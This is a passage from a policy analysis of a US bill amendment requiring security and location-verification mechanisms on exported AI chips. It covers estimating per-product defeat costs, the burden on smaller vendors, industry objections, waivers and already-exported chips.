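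Huizenga's text also requires an estimate of what it would cost to tamper with chips, or otherwise circumvent their protection, "at-scale". The first estimate would be due within two years of enactment, with updates in each of the following three years. But the requirement to use chip security mechanisms would start within one year, and the initial assessment must cover the cost of implementing them but need not cover the cost of defeating them. Commerce could therefore choose its first mechanisms before estimating what it would cost to defeat them.

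The later estimate could also miss the weakest chip, because the amendment directs Commerce to examine methods of protection but doesn't expressly require a figure for each product. Suppose A, B and C all use the same ping protocol, and A accounts for 80% of sales and B and C for 10% each. The average defeat cost, weighted by sales, is $5,790. A report that gave only this average would make the protocol look strong, even though someone could defeat it on B for $400.

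Estimating the cost of defeating each product would show how the products differ. Evaluators would attack every certified chip, including old generations, under one common plan and calculate the cost of defeating 100, 10,000 and 100,000 chips, since the weakest product can depend on the number of chips. They should also record whether the attack would alert officials. The clause refers to tampering with "a covered integrated circuit product", which would allow Commerce to estimate costs product by product. The report to Congress may have a classified annex, where Commerce could put the ranking if it decided not to publish grades.

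With these estimates, Commerce could choose which chips to cap and where to send inspectors, and would know when a new attack had changed which chips were cheapest to break. The estimates would be uncertain, perhaps by a factor of several, but they could still separate a chip that costs $400 to break from one that costs $7,000.

### Smaller vendors and competition

Security requirements have large fixed costs, which are easier to bear for a company that sells many chips. If hardening a product costs $50 million, a vendor that sells a million chips pays $50 per chip, and one that sells 10,000 pays $5,000. On a $30,000 accelerator, $5,000 is about 17% of the price. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an added cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations require it.

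A basic location check would be much less of a burden. IAPS's estimate of under $1 million comes to less than $100 per chip even for the vendor with 10,000 sales. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A small vendor would struggle to pay for such a network alone, but all the vendors could share one, and a demonstration on H100 chips used existing Google cloud servers. The threat to smaller vendors therefore comes mainly from requirements for stronger hardware.

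A small vendor's weak chip may also do little harm. Suppose B's vendor exports 10,000 chips a year and smugglers can obtain 1,000 of them. An adversary who wants 10,000 chips that year would use 1,000 of B and 9,000 of C, for $13.9 million. Removing B from the list would raise the cost only to $15 million. A regulator could reasonably let such a vendor sell a limited number of chips before it has to meet the higher bar. The allowance would have to shrink if many vendors used it, because smugglers could obtain 20,000 chips a year from 20 vendors with similarly weak chips, which would bring the cost back down to $4 million.

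Large vendors have other advantages. Nvidia can make tracking a condition of its official partner status, which gives cloud companies preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers waiting for scarce chips have good reason to accept. A small vendor trying to win its first customers has no such leverage. Google already tracks its in-house AI chips for security purposes, two sources told Reuters in 2025, so complying might cost it little for the chips it keeps. If Commerce built its rules around the largest companies' existing systems, it could raise rivals' costs without making their chips harder to defeat.

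The industry's main objections concern the technology and its effect on sales. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their feasibility. Trade associations also argued that location checks needed validation at global scale before the law took effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide that validation. It adds that prototypes already work on H100 chips and that Nvidia has called software-based location verification technically feasible.

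Supporters are probably right that vendors can make a location check work, but a successful demonstration with cooperative users doesn't show that the check would resist a smuggler who owns the machine. Commerce could start with a limited set of countries and customers, and have evaluators try to defeat the system before expanding it.

Lead time is a stronger objection to requiring new hardware than to requiring software. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, while IAPS estimated that a software rollout might take as little as six months, according to Transformer. The 2025 bill would have allowed 180 days. The June amendment allows a year for the first requirements, which can rely on audits or software. On that timetable, it would be reasonable to ask a vendor to use attestation keys its chips already have, but not to produce a new Caliptra-based chip.

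The industry also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and turn to Huawei. CSIS asks whether technical controls would preserve or erode global trust in US technology. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia said there were none. A ping-based check needs neither a backdoor nor access to the customer's data, and an open component such as OpenTitan would let foreign experts inspect part of the design. Some buyers may still object to any tracking that Washington requires. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei was far behind in quality and scale, which limited this risk at the time.

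The June amendment allows for waivers if that changes. Commerce could waive any of the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and existing powers could not deal adequately with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to find the requirements inconsistent with national security and give Congress at least 30 days' notice with detailed figures. A waiver might protect sales, but if it covered only some products, the exempt ones could become the easiest to divert.

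Nvidia also said in October 2026 that the chip diversion found by authorities and the press was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had, Infobae reports in Spanish. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate, which would make smuggled chips about a third of China's AI computing power.

### Chips already sold

None of the five responses does much about weak chips that are already abroad. A higher bar, a better grade or a new component applies to future products, while caps and suspensions limit future sales. The June amendment would likewise apply its enhanced mechanisms when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that stayed with its owner would not need them.

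The transfer rule would still apply to some older chips. A cloud company might have to add a mechanism before selling its used accelerators to another firm in the same foreign country. An honest reseller would probably comply, perhaps by arranging an audit. A smuggler would ignore the rule, but a buyer could no longer plausibly claim that an undocumented second-hand chip was legal.

Commerce would also have authority to verify the ownership and location of chips already exported. It could start by asking owners of large stocks of the weakest models to prove that they still had them. Some of these chips would need only new software, although Nvidia's tool reportedly lacks cryptographic attestation for Hopper chips. Owners can refuse an update, so vendors might need to make new orders conditional on tracking the customer's whole fleet. That would give a cloud company a reason to cooperate only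 if it still wanted to buy more chips.

Another option, suggested by Petrie and Aarne, is to add a security processor to existing systems, either in a spare slot or in place of the network card, which connects the accelerator to other machines. A third party could make such a part for several vendors' products, so older chips might share a security component without a redesign. However, an owner could remove the part more easily than circuits inside the chip, unless a protective enclosure held the part and chip together. Someone would also have to install it at each data centre, and chips already smuggled would be out of reach.
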